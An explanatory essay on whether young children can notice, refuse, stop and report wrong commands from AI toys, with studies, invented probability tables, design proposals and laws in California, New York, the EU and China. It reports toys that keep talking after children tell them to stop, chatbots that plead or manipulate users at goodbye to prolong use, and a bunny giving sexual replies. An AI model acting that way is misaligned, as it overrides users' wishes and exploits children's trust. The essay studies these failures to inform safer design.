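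## Can a young child supervise a device or contest its commands?

A girl may judge correctly that her AI bear has told her to do something silly, but she still has to act on that judgement. To contest the command, she has to notice that the bear gave one, suspect that it is wrong, refuse, stop the bear if it keeps insisting, reach an adult, and get the adult to believe her. Supervising the bear takes the same abilities, but she also has to watch it while she is busy with something else.

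No published study appears to have followed young children through all six steps with an AI toy. Dangol and colleagues came closest. In two sessions in October 2025, eight children aged 6 to 11 played with Curio's toys Gabbo, Grem and Grok, then completed comic strips about toys that misbehave. Adults sat with them throughout, so the children were never alone with a toy, as a child might be in her bedroom.

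### Telling a toy to stop

The children quickly noticed when a toy did something they didn't want, but they struggled to stop it. The toys switch off when someone says "go to sleep", and the adults told the children this. One boy, called Elias in the paper, tried "Go to bed", then asked whether the toy could go to bed "for like two seconds". The toy kept suggesting things to do. It shut down only after an adult helped him again, and Elias complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

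Another group told the toy to stop playing a song, then repeated "go to sleep" louder and louder while shaking and banging the toy. Elias and his partner Owen also tried "Stop. You're arrested," but their toy talked over them. They gave up and asked it for a joke, because it had been offering to do something funny.

Any adult would have understood "go to bed", so this was more the toy's failing than the children's. Two of the boys said Alexa interrupts less and responds faster, which suggests a better device would have made the same children look more capable.

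When orders failed, some children treated the toy like a naughty child. One drew Grok in water, as a "timeout" for not listening. In a comic strip where the toy asks for $4.99 a month to remember a child's friends, a girl called Sofia haggled with the toy over the price, although the toy doesn't set it. The seven- to nine-year-olds in Xiao's study similarly corrected their toys in conversation and left the settings alone.

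In another strip, Sofia does seek help. The toy calls her a cry baby, she challenges it, it brushes her off, and she turns to her seven-year-old sister. That is a good idea, though her sister probably can't change the settings either.

### What children think the toy knows and wants

A child is more likely to doubt a command if she knows the device can be wrong. Langer and colleagues asked their 37 children, aged six to ten, about the "SmartBot" that had supposedly written some of the texts. All but two said it was not alive, and only eight said it had feelings. But about half said it could think for itself, make decisions and choose to do things. Eight thought it always gave correct information. Older and younger children's answers did not differ significantly.

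These answers need some caution because some of the children probably understood "think for itself" differently from the researchers. The children credited a human teacher with only slightly more of this kind of independence than the bot, and less than half of the maximum.

Most of the children knew that the bot could be wrong, but a child also needs to be able to tell which answers are wrong. A child who thinks the toy makes its own decisions may try to persuade it, as Sofia did, when she should ask who set it up.

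Growing older doesn't always make children more sceptical of machines. The review *Young Children and Voice Search* describes earlier research in which children of 8 and 11, but not 5-year-olds, believed that computers already held the results of every possible calculation. Knowing more about computers had given the older children a new reason to defer to them. Older children do separate cleverness from kindness better. In the study by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, children from about seven also rated the thinking robot as smarter than the loving one.

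Children also watch for particular kinds of bad behaviour. When Xiao and colleagues let children write rules for their own talking toys, 41 of 71 wrote rules against rudeness, such as swearing or bullying, and 27 wrote rules against hurting people or their feelings. A few mentioned telling the truth or avoiding unsafe behaviour. These rules are sensible, but a mistaken instruction would break hardly any of them if it were polite and caring.

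In about 61% of their messages, the same children tested their toys by trying to find out who the toy was, what it knew, what it could do or what it remembered. Their teachers had encouraged this, partly with a lesson on catching AI mistakes in which the children checked the toy's answers against *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. So children of seven to nine can check a device when they have the right book and a teacher who encourages them to, but a child at home rarely has either.

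### The six steps at four, six and nine

The table gives a rough estimate for each age. The entries for four-year-olds are based on general research on child development, because the children in the toy studies above were all at least six.

| Step | About four | About six | About nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the command | Notices a plain order, but may take "let's check those spots" as a game | Notices most orders and misses some hints | Notices many hints too, when paying attention |
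| Suspect it is wrong | If it contradicts what she can see or a rule she knows well | Also if the toy has just made obvious mistakes | Can also wonder what the company wants from her |
| Refuse | Says no easily, but may then do it anyway | Can often hold out for a few minutes | Can refuse and explain why |
| Stop the device | Needs a simple switch that she has practised using | Can use a switch, but may forget an exact phrase | Can learn the phrase, and perhaps remove the battery |
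| Reach an adult | Can shout or walk to one nearby | Can look for one around the house | Can also telephone |
| Get the adult to believe her | May give a muddled account | Can repeat roughly what the toy said | Can tell the story in order and point to a transcript |

A device that says "Stay here" is telling the child not to go and get an adult, which otherwise looks like the easiest step because small children fetch their parents so often. A device's commands can therefore make a later step harder, and a child who is good at the other steps may never get to use those skills.

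A child may find it hard to get an adult to believe her, because "Bear told me to" sounds like an excuse. In a 2017 meta-analysis of experiments in which adults judged whether children were lying, the adults were right only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A very young child may not mention the bear at all. Marjorie Taylor and colleagues found in 1994 that four- and five-year-olds often claim to have always known something they have only just learned. A girl whose bear taught her to shut the door when the alarm beeps might tell her father that she has always known to do that.

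### What an adult overseer has to be able to do

The EU's AI Act contains a useful list of what supervision takes. Its Article 14 is about AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the list makes a good yardstick whether or not the article covers any toy. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text, the people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

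- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or to disregard or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or stop it with a button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

A four-year-old can ignore a toy bear, and she can press a large button if someone has shown her how. But if she asks the bear about a noise, she can't be expected to know that it may have received her words and not the noise. Like most adults, she also won't remind herself that people rely too much on machines.

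A nine-year-old is much closer to being able to supervise a device. He can disregard a silly instruction, switch a toy off, and understand that it makes things up. He will probably be worst at staying aware of how much he relies on it, since some twelve-year-olds in Tanzania abandoned sums they could do because a robot had been right about harder ones.

A stop button that works for every child at every moment suits a device meant for play much better than one meant to guard the child. A child who switches off a toy that won't stop singing loses only the song, but if she can switch off a device that warns her father when she opens the front door, she can do so just before she opens it.

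The Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A child who can tell that her bear is wrong may still lack the authority to overrule it, for example if her father has told her to do what it says at bedtime.

### The bear and the smoke alarm, with numbers

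In the earlier example, a five-year-old asks her bear about a beeping noise, and it tells her to stay in her room and shut the door. Suppose the command is wrong. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming she has managed all the earlier steps. The last column shows the final result if that step alone were certain to succeed.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far | Final result if this step were certain |
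|---|---|---|---|
| She notices that it is a command | 90% | 90% | 3.9% |
| She suspects it is wrong | 20% | 18% | 17.6% |
| She refuses | 70% | 12.6% | 5.0% |
| She stops the bear | 50% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| She reaches her father | 80% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| He believes her | 70% | 3.5% | 5.0% |

The child completes every step only about 3.5% of the time, although she has at least an even chance at each step except becoming suspicious. She becomes suspicious 20% of the time, so she would succeed no more often than that even if she were perfect at everything else. Making her reliably suspicious would multiply her chances by five, while a better off switch would at most double them.

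That ranking depends on the invented 20%, but a low figure seems right for a command that sounds like sensible safety advice. The weakest step would be different for another command. For example, the children who wanted a song to end had no doubt that the toy was in the wrong, and their only difficulty was stopping it.

The child doesn't always need to complete every step. If there really is a fire, noticing, suspecting and refusing are enough to get her out of the room, and the chance that she does all three is 12.6%. The later steps matter more for getting somebody to correct the bear before it says the same thing again.

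Her father could also give her a rule she can follow without suspecting the bear: "If anything beeps, come and find me." Suppose the chance that she remembers the rule is 70%, the chance that she then follows it instead of the bear is 70%, and the chance that she reaches him is 80%. He would then come to look 39% of the time. He can hear the chirp himself and judge what it means, so she doesn't have to persuade him of anything. But the rule covers only beeps, and no parent can think of a rule for everything a bear might say.

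### Can parents supervise instead?

Parents are the obvious supervisors, and some toys give them transcripts, alerts and time limits. But if a boy and his toy talk for 40 minutes a day, at a combined 100 words a minute, the day's transcript runs to 4,000 words. Reading it would take a parent about 17 minutes every evening, and few will keep that up for long.

The transcript also arrives late and leaves things out. A father who reads "Stay here and shut the door" at nine in the evening will see what looks like decent fire safety advice. The transcript doesn't include the chirp or show that his daughter sat on her bed for half an hour.

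Alerts save parents from reading every conversation, but they depend on software that recognises trouble. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test on young people's conversations with generative AI in which the best moderation system missed roughly one risky interaction in three. False alerts are another problem. Suppose a toy gives one dangerous reply in 1,000, and its software catches two-thirds of those but also flags 1% of harmless replies. At 40 replies a day, the toy would give about one dangerous reply every 25 days. The software would have a one-in-three chance of missing it, and the parent would get about ten false alerts in the same period. After a month or two, many parents would stop opening the alerts.

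There is evidence that parents miss much of how their children use AI companions, but it concerns teenagers. Berkane and colleagues compared 139 Reddit posts from parenting forums with 1,489 from teenagers' forums, all about young people's use of AI companions. They argue that parents learn of a problem when it leaves a trace outside the chat, as hours of late-night use do, or when it stands out in the chat log, as sexual messages do. Telling a chatbot about a fight with a friend does neither, and parents most often overlooked this kind of emotional support. Among the parents' posts, 39% described restricting use, 37% described monitoring it, and only 3%, or about four posts, described joining in.

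Parents of small children have some advantages. A mother in the next room can hear a talking bear, and she can sit down and play too. A four-year-old is also less likely than a teenager to hide what she does. But Berkane and colleagues mention research in which parents treated single events, such as a mention of suicide, as high-risk, while experts in child development looked for patterns over time. A toy could gradually become a child's main source of comfort without ever saying anything alarming, and her parents might not notice.

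Even adults whose job is to supervise AI do it imperfectly. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a warning that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea", although people often judge AI decisions poorly. Parents also don't have the duties that the Act gives to professional users. The German engineering association VDE notes that the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Parents aren't trained to oversee a companion device, and they can't do it while they are asleep or at work.

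Parents can probably supervise a toy that a child uses for half an hour while they are in the room, but they can't do much about what it says at six in the morning, when some parents most want it to keep a child occupied.

### When the device is right and the parent is wrong

So far, the adult has corrected problems. Hertie School's *In Wired, Joanna J Bryson discusses the future of AI for childcare* summarises an essay in which Bryson and the AI ethicist Ronny Bogani consider who might be liable for robot nannies and how they could change social relationships. A device that contradicts a parent would raise both issues.

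A mother might tell her six-year-old son that he can't have a story because he didn't tidy up. If he says he did, his robot could say, "He tidied for 20 minutes," and have a recording. That gives the boy evidence, which helps with the hardest part of contesting an adult's decision. Many children would love such a robot. But if this happens every week, he may learn to appeal to the robot whenever he disagrees with his mother, and she may feel that she is on trial. The recording could also mislead, since the robot might have counted playing with blocks as tidying.

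The case for the robot to speak up is stronger when the stakes are higher. Suppose the mother hands her son a biscuit, and the robot has a record of his nut allergy and has seen nuts on the packet. It should obviously say something. It could say "Please check the packet" to the mother, which points her to the evidence and leaves her in charge, or it could tell the boy "Don't eat that", which asks him to choose between the robot and his mother. Telling the mother is better if she is listening. If she has already left the room, the robot should tell the boy to wait, because waiting for a biscuit does him no harm if the robot is mistaken.

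### When the child is right and the parent is wrong

Suppose a father has set the bear to tell his daughter to stay in bed until seven. At half past five she is sick and wants to get up, but the bear repeats the rule. Her father would want her to get up too, if he knew. He made a reasonable rule without thinking of this case, so she isn't really defying him by breaking it, and a bear that held her to it would be applying the rule more strictly than he would.

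The problem is much worse if the father is the danger, because a girl might tell her bear that he hurts her, and the bear might send an alert to his phone. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021), which explains how children's rights apply to digital technology, recognises that parents or carers sometimes threaten a child's safety, and that the child's privacy may then be vital. It also warns that monitoring tools can keep a child from reaching a helpline.

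Sending such alerts to somebody outside the family would protect this girl, but it would also send strangers to the homes of innocent parents whenever a toy misheard. This is a real risk, since My Baby Bunny responded to a question about the word "sexual" as if the speaker wanted to die. Until the toys hear much better, a teacher or grandparent who knows the child is probably a safer person for her to tell. The toy should at least not tell the person she fears what she said.

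### When obeying saves the child

In a real fire, a child who stops to question a correct instruction could die. A smoke alarm trial by Gary Smith and colleagues in Ohio, published in 2018, suggests how much a voice can help. They tested 176 sleeping children aged 5 to 12 who had learned an escape routine. Alarms using the mother's voice woke nearly nine in ten, while a conventional tone woke about half. With the voice alarms, roughly 85% escaped within the time allowed, compared with 51% with the tone.

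Almost every child who woke up also escaped, whichever alarm they heard, so the voice helped mainly by waking them. The trial shows that many children of this age can follow a practised routine when half asleep, but not that they obey a voice more readily than a beep. Children should follow such a routine without first assessing whether the alarm is reliable.

Whether a child should obey a device without checking depends on what happens if the command is wrong. Suppose a toy bear shouts "Get out and find Daddy!" at a girl a hundred times over the years, and 99 times it is only burnt toast. If she always obeys, she is briefly interrupted 99 times, and obeying may save her life once. Obeying "Stay here and shut the door" could kill her if the command is wrong, but it is sometimes right, so she can't simply learn to ignore it.

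As a rough rule, a child can safely obey a device that sends her to a trusted adult, and should be wary of one that keeps her away from adults or asks her to touch something dangerous. Even a four-year-old could learn a simple version of this rule. But she might stop responding if the device raises too many false alarms, over burnt toast for example, just as adults ignore car alarms.

### "Evolving capacities" and the right to be heard

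Children's rights law uses the term "evolving capacities" for the idea that a child's say should grow with her abilities. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which almost every country except the United States has ratified, requires parents' guidance to fit these capacities. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child describes their development as a "gradual acquisition of competencies, understanding and agency" and adds that competence develops unevenly across skills and activities.

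A six-year-old may know whether she is hungry, tired or frightened better than any device can detect it, yet know almost nothing about gas. Her objection to "Finish your dinner" therefore deserves more weight than her objection to "Come away from the cooker". A single age at which children may overrule a device would be too late for some commands and too early for others.

The Convention also gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them in matters that affect her, and to have them given due weight according to her age and maturity. Adults may still decide against her. If a girl says that the bear scares her at night, her father should find out why, even if he then decides to keep it.

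In its general comment, the Committee applies this mainly to policies and product design. It wants governments to make sure that companies consult children and consider their views when developing products. It also calls for complaint procedures that are free, safe, confidential and child-friendly. A nine-year-old might be able to use such a procedure with some help, but a four-year-old is more likely to show her objection by throwing the bear, so an adult has to notice and ask her about it.

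For very young children, the Committee puts more weight on protection. It says precautions may be necessary in the early years, depending on a technology's design and purpose, and that devices should not replace time with parents or other children. It also wants parents' monitoring to be proportionate and to change as the child grows. Reading everything a three-year-old says to her bear may be reasonable, but it is much harder to defend when the child is nine and thinks she is talking in private.

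### Are human carers any easier to contest?

One objection is that this asks too much of the bear, since a four-year-old can't supervise a babysitter either. If a babysitter told her to stay in her room and shut the door, she would probably do it, and she couldn't check the babysitter's references or fire her. Parents still hire babysitters, and most children come to no harm.

This reply is largely right about the child, but it overlooks the carer. Small children rarely win by argument. They cry, go stiff, hide under the table or say "no" 15 times, and a decent adult sees that something is wrong and looks into it. The same child, with no more skill, can therefore contest a person's commands more effectively than a device's. A babysitter on the landing would also hear the chirp. Elias said no in half a dozen ways that any babysitter would have understood, but the toy kept offering him fun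 adventures.

A device could record a child's every objection and pass it to a parent at once, whereas a bad babysitter can ignore a child all evening and tell the parents that everything went well. If devices did this reliably, some children might find their commands easier to contest than those of the people who look after them now.

It would be unreasonable to reject a device just because a four-year-old can't supervise it, since she can't supervise human carers either. In a nursery, a manager, other adults in the room and visiting inspectors oversee the staff, but an AI bear in a child's bedroom is usually overseen only by a parent elsewhere in the house.

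## What designs and laws could make such devices safe?

The maker of an AI bear can build rules into its software about what it must never say to a child, much as a nursery manager can give such rules to new staff. The maker can do this before the bear is sold and change the rules afterwards. The table lists seven possible measures, the failure each addresses, and what published research with children shows.

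| Measure | Failure it addresses | Tests with children |
|---|---|---|
| Give safety commands only from a short, checked list | The bear makes up a dangerous instruction | None with toys; in the Ohio smoke alarm trial, children of 5 to 12 followed a practised routine |
| Hand over to an adult | The child has only the bear to turn to | None; adults testing one toy's alerts found that they came late |
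| Admit uncertainty | The child believes a wrong answer | Some, using human speakers, or chatbots with older learners |
| Accept "no" | The child objects and the bear carries on | Eight children struggled to stop existing toys; no test of a better one |
| End a session without pleading | The child feels she has to stay | None |
| Fade prompts over time | The child never does the job unprompted | None lasting months |
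| Provide a stop control a child can use | The child can't switch the bear off | A spoken phrase worked badly at ages 6 to 11; no test of a button |

### Checked commands and a call to an adult

A toy bear that gives safety instructions only from a checked list of recordings could still use its language model to chat about dinosaurs. A second program would read each reply before the bear spoke it. If the reply told the child what to do about fire, heights, medicines, electricity or roads, the program would discard it and play a recording from the list, such as "Go and find a grown-up." A fire officer could check a list of 20 recordings in a few minutes.

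The program would sometimes miss a dangerous reply, because a sentence like "Let's try checking those spots" contains no alarming words. In the earlier example, a child who heard 40 replies a day heard a dangerous one about every 25 days. If the program caught 95% of the dangerous replies, she would hear one about every 500 days. If it also stopped 1% of harmless replies, it would send her to a grown-up needlessly nearly three times a week, which would be annoying but much safer than letting a dangerous reply through.

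The program could also check the child's questions for signs of danger. In the smoke alarm example, suppose it recognises "What's that beeping?" as a safety matter 90% of the time. The bear then says "Go and find Daddy" and rings her father's phone. Using the same invented figures as before, the girl follows the instruction 70% of the time and then finds him 80% of the time, so she reaches him in 56% of these cases. If the call independently gets through 80% of the time, at least one of the two works in about 91% of them. Allowing for the times the program doesn't recognise the question, he learns about the beeping about 82% of the time. When the girl had to contest a wrong command herself, she completed every step only 3.5% of the time.

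A handover also needs a second adult in case the first doesn't answer. That person could help a child whose father is the danger, but only if the father doesn't choose the contacts.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Young children already notice how sure people sound. In 2001, the psychologists Mark Sabbagh and Dare Baldwin reported that three- and four-year-olds learned new words better from a speaker who seemed to know them than from one who seemed unsure.

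Even a rough signal of uncertainty could be much more useful to a child than general doubt. Suppose a toy makes 40 statements in a day, two of them false, and sounds unsure about one of the false statements and three of the true ones. A child who believes all but those four avoids one false belief and misses three true ones. The generally suspicious child in the earlier example rejected 19 true statements for every false one she avoided.

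When the toy is unsure about something dangerous, it should say so and add advice that is safe either way. For example, it should say "I don't know if that pan is hot, so don't touch it," rather than only that it doesn't know.

### Stopping when the child says stop

A toy could treat "no", "go to bed" or crying as a request to stop talking. If a boy says no when a toy bear tells him to brush his teeth, the bear could go quiet and let his father know. His father would still decide whether he has to brush them.

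A large button would probably be easier for a four-year-old to use to stop the device than a spoken phrase. Researchers could test this inexpensively by giving some children a button and others a phrase, asking them to stop a singing toy, and repeating the test a week later. On a device that also guards the child, the button should turn off the conversation but leave any smoke alarm or door sensor running.

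Makers can also stop their toys from pleading to keep users talking. PIRG's researchers found in 2026 that Miko 3 was less likely than before to protest when they ended a conversation, and that its chatbot could be turned off completely, Giella reports. But pleading may be profitable, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to makers. In experiments with adults, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that manipulative replies to a goodbye increased further use of a companion chatbot by up to 14 times.

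### California's ban

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026. From 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031, the law bans making or selling in the state any toy that includes a companion chatbot.

CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as any physical item that a company designs, makes or markets for under-16s to play with. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several interactions. The chatbot definition excludes stand-alone smart speakers that work as voice assistants, unless they sustain a relationship or say things likely to stir the user's emotions.

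No court has yet interpreted these definitions for toys, so the last column is an estimate.

| Device | Is it a toy? | Is it a companion chatbot? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plush bear that chats and remembers the child | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Plush bear that plays 20 recorded instructions | Yes | No, because its replies aren't adaptive | Allowed |
| Watch that tells a child to come home | Not unless its maker designs or sells it for play | Only if it also acts as a friend | Allowed |
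| Smart speaker that reads out reminders | Probably not | No | Allowed |
| Smart speaker that says it missed the child | Probably not | Probably | Probably allowed |
| Home robot that befriends a child and runs her routine | Depends on its design and marketing | Yes | Unclear |

Home robots are the hardest to classify. Miko describes its product as "an educational robot", but the robot also tells stories and the company markets it as a companion, so a judge could reasonably consider its use play.

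Whether the ban covers a device depends on its role in play and companionship, not on how many orders it gives. A household robot that directs a child all day could therefore be legal if it doesn't act as her friend, while a friendly bear is banned even if it never gives an order. The law keeps the toys it covers out of shops, which prevents both bad commands and dependence.

The bill's opponents wanted clearer limits. The Civil Justice Association of California complained that the definition of a toy could cover products that are not mainly toys, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft. Retailers asked to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final text doesn't include that condition.

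An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but it may be hard to prove in court that a device has made a child dependent. An earlier California law, SB 243, already requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, though few four-year-olds will talk to a device for that long.

SB 867 also doesn't address toys that children already own. If makers leave the business because of such bans, they might shut down the servers those toys need, and some children could lose a companion as suddenly as Moxie's owners did. The law doesn't require makers to keep a toy running or to help families prepare for its shutdown.

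### Would a ban preserve ignorance?

Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, opposed the bill shortly before it passed. In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Hinduja (2026) argues that a ban removes the conditions researchers need. Short laboratory sessions can't show how a talking toy affects a child over a year, so researchers have to study toys that families are using. If nobody can buy these toys, California may know no more about their effects in 2031 than it does now.

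Hinduja also objects that the ban treats careful and careless companies alike. A maker that gives parents transcripts and deletes recordings after 90 days has to leave the market along with one that does neither, so companies gain nothing by being careful. The ban also doesn't cover chatbots on phones and tablets, which children can still use. Hinduja prefers enforceable standards, and cites the teddy bear Kumma as evidence that public testing can get a toy fixed within weeks.

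The sponsors answer that the standards don't exist yet. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, says it "hits the pause button" so the state can work out proper protections, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also told the Assembly committee that young children often see conversational AI as an authority and may follow its recommendations even when they are wrong. So the ban's supporters had commands in mind, though the text doesn't mention them.

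Hinduja is right that a pause produces no knowledge by itself, and SB 867 doesn't order any studies. But talking toys had been sold freely for years without producing much knowledge either. The Cambridge team found only seven relevant studies. Kumma is also a selective example, since Alilo's bunny failed PIRG's tests again after its maker had promised a review.

Researchers could compare children in California with children in a state where the toys remain on sale, but they would need a very large sample. Suppose 15% of families in the other state own a talking toy, and owning one raises a child's chance of serious trouble making friends from 5% to 10%. Even if no children in California had such toys, the rates in the two states would differ by only 0.75 percentage points. Researchers would need about 14,000 children in each state to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The randomised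 trial described earlier needed about 430 per group. California could allow such a trial as an exception to the ban, and that would largely answer Hinduja.

### New York's two laws

New York has also banned these toys for children aged 12 and under, for five years from 22 February 2027. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. Senator Andrew Gounardes, its sponsor, wanted a pause so that "experts can study the impact on kids", according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*. The first version the Senate printed required an official report on chatbot toys, but the version that passed does not include this requirement.

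A second New York law bars companies from offering under-18s a chatbot that pretends to be human, builds emotional dependency, encourages self-harm or has sexually explicit conversations, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Each violation can cost up to $25,000. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, adds that companies must stop chatbots from pretending to be a friend. The law is closer to Hinduja's preference for standards, because a company can comply by changing its product.

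The January 2026 draft from the New York State Senate included detailed rules on emotional appeals, unprompted questions about a child's feelings, and the use of personal information the child had shared more than 12 hours earlier. Under the 12-hour rule, a toy bear could not ask in the evening about a bad dream a boy had described the night before. The draft even treated a chatbot's use of "I" and "me" as unsafe, which seems excessive for a toy in a game of make-believe.

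The same draft covered encouragement to keep secrets, withdraw from other people or avoid asking suitable adults for help. These are among the most dangerous commands a device could give. The draft probably would not have covered "Stay here and shut the door", because that command keeps a child from her father only by accident.

### A safety mark on the box

The University of Cambridge report on AI toys recommends new safety kitemarks, which show that a product meets a standard, and limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. It also recommends that makers consult safeguarding specialists and test toys with children before release. In the report's survey of early-years staff, 69% said their sector needed more guidance.

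These proposals address dependence directly, but they would reduce bad commands only if testers looked for such commands. Another recommendation, keeping the toy in a shared family space, could help more with bad commands because an adult might hear them.

A safety mark printed on a box also can't change when the maker updates the software. Suppose the mark meant that fewer than one reply in 10,000 was dangerous. To establish that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 replies with no dangerous ones, and they would have to repeat the test after every important update. Software could simulate the child in most of this testing, but real children would still have to take part, because a program may not mumble or change the subject as a four-year-old does.

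A good label should also show whether the toy gives instructions, who writes them, and whether a child can switch it off. Parents need to know this as much as they need to know where the toy's recordings go.

### Campaigners, shops and a bunny

*Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* (Verghese, 2026), a press release from the American campaign group Fairplay, describes a letter that more than 155 groups and experts sent to Amazon and eBay on 23 November 2026. They asked the companies to suspend sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show that the toys are safe, including for children's development. They also asked them to end listings that call chatbots friends or emotional companions, and to refund families who had already bought the toys. Some listings had "for kids 3+" in the title but an age range of 16 to 18 in their settings.

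In the United States and Canada, Amazon soon removed toys from Miko, Curio, Alilo and other makers. It said brands "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements", Giella reports. Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few toys and that it was still unclear how the company would approve others. Parents therefore can't tell whether approval involves any test of the commands toys give or of children's dependence on them.

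eBay went further on 4 December, according to Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, by announcing a ban on all its marketplaces. Its new policy covers toys "designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot", as quoted by Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. Like California's law, this could leave out a watch or household robot that a company doesn't sell as a toy.

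The British government began investigating a plush bunny for children aged three and up after campaigners reported that it had given sexual replies to an adult posing as a young child. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the bunny was one of at least 28 AI toys that campaigners found on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Amazon removed it, but one campaign group said it was off sale for only about 48 hours. Mortimer also reports that later in November, 52 MPs and peers asked the Business Secretary to use existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys until they are proven safe.

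The investigation is about what the bunny said, but the voice cloning offered in its listing matters more for commands, because it would let the bunny speak in a parent's voice. A child who hears "Come downstairs" in her mother's voice may have no way to tell that her mother never said it. This could be useful in a fire, but the toy's mistaken commands would also carry a parent's authority.

From July to October 2026, the British government also asked the public for evidence on toy safety, covering chemicals and the risks of AI toys, China News Service reported. That could lead to rules on toys that give children commands or make them dependent, but the request itself doesn't restrict any toy.

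### Rules in the EU, China and Washington

The EU's AI Act already bans AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of a particular age group to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Parliament's public explanation gives the example of a voice-activated toy that encourages dangerous behaviour in children. The ban therefore covers some commands, and perhaps the worst cases of manipulating children's attachment. It probably wouldn't cover a single mistaken answer about a smoke alarm.

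The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the human oversight in Article 14, would cover a toy's AI only if the law requires an outside body to assess the toy and the AI is either the regulated product itself or a safety component of it. Makers can assess many toys themselves if they follow recognised standards, so the rules might not cover an ordinary talking bear. The rules were due to apply to such products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

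A separate EU regulation on toy safety will require makers to consider risks to children's mental health as well as physical dangers. Depending on the standards experts write, the safety check could then cover children's dependence. But the regulation applies only from August 2030, when a child who was three in 2026 will be seven.

China's rules on human-like AI, which took effect in July 2026, deal with dependence more directly. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered products and services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, companies could not aim to replace social contact or make users dependent. They had to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, provide an easy way to leave, and stop the service promptly when the user asked. If a user spoke of suicide, a person had to take over the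 conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. These provisions resemble three of the design measures above, namely a usable stop control, an ending without pleading, and a handover to an adult. The draft had no comparable requirement for everyday instructions such as "stay in your room".

In the United States, the main federal rule for these toys is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It protects recordings of a child's conversations but doesn't govern what the toy tells the child to do. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to ban chatbots in children's toys. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a broader bill, the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Both bills target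 AI that talks with children or befriends them, so a watch that only gives orders could fall outside them too.
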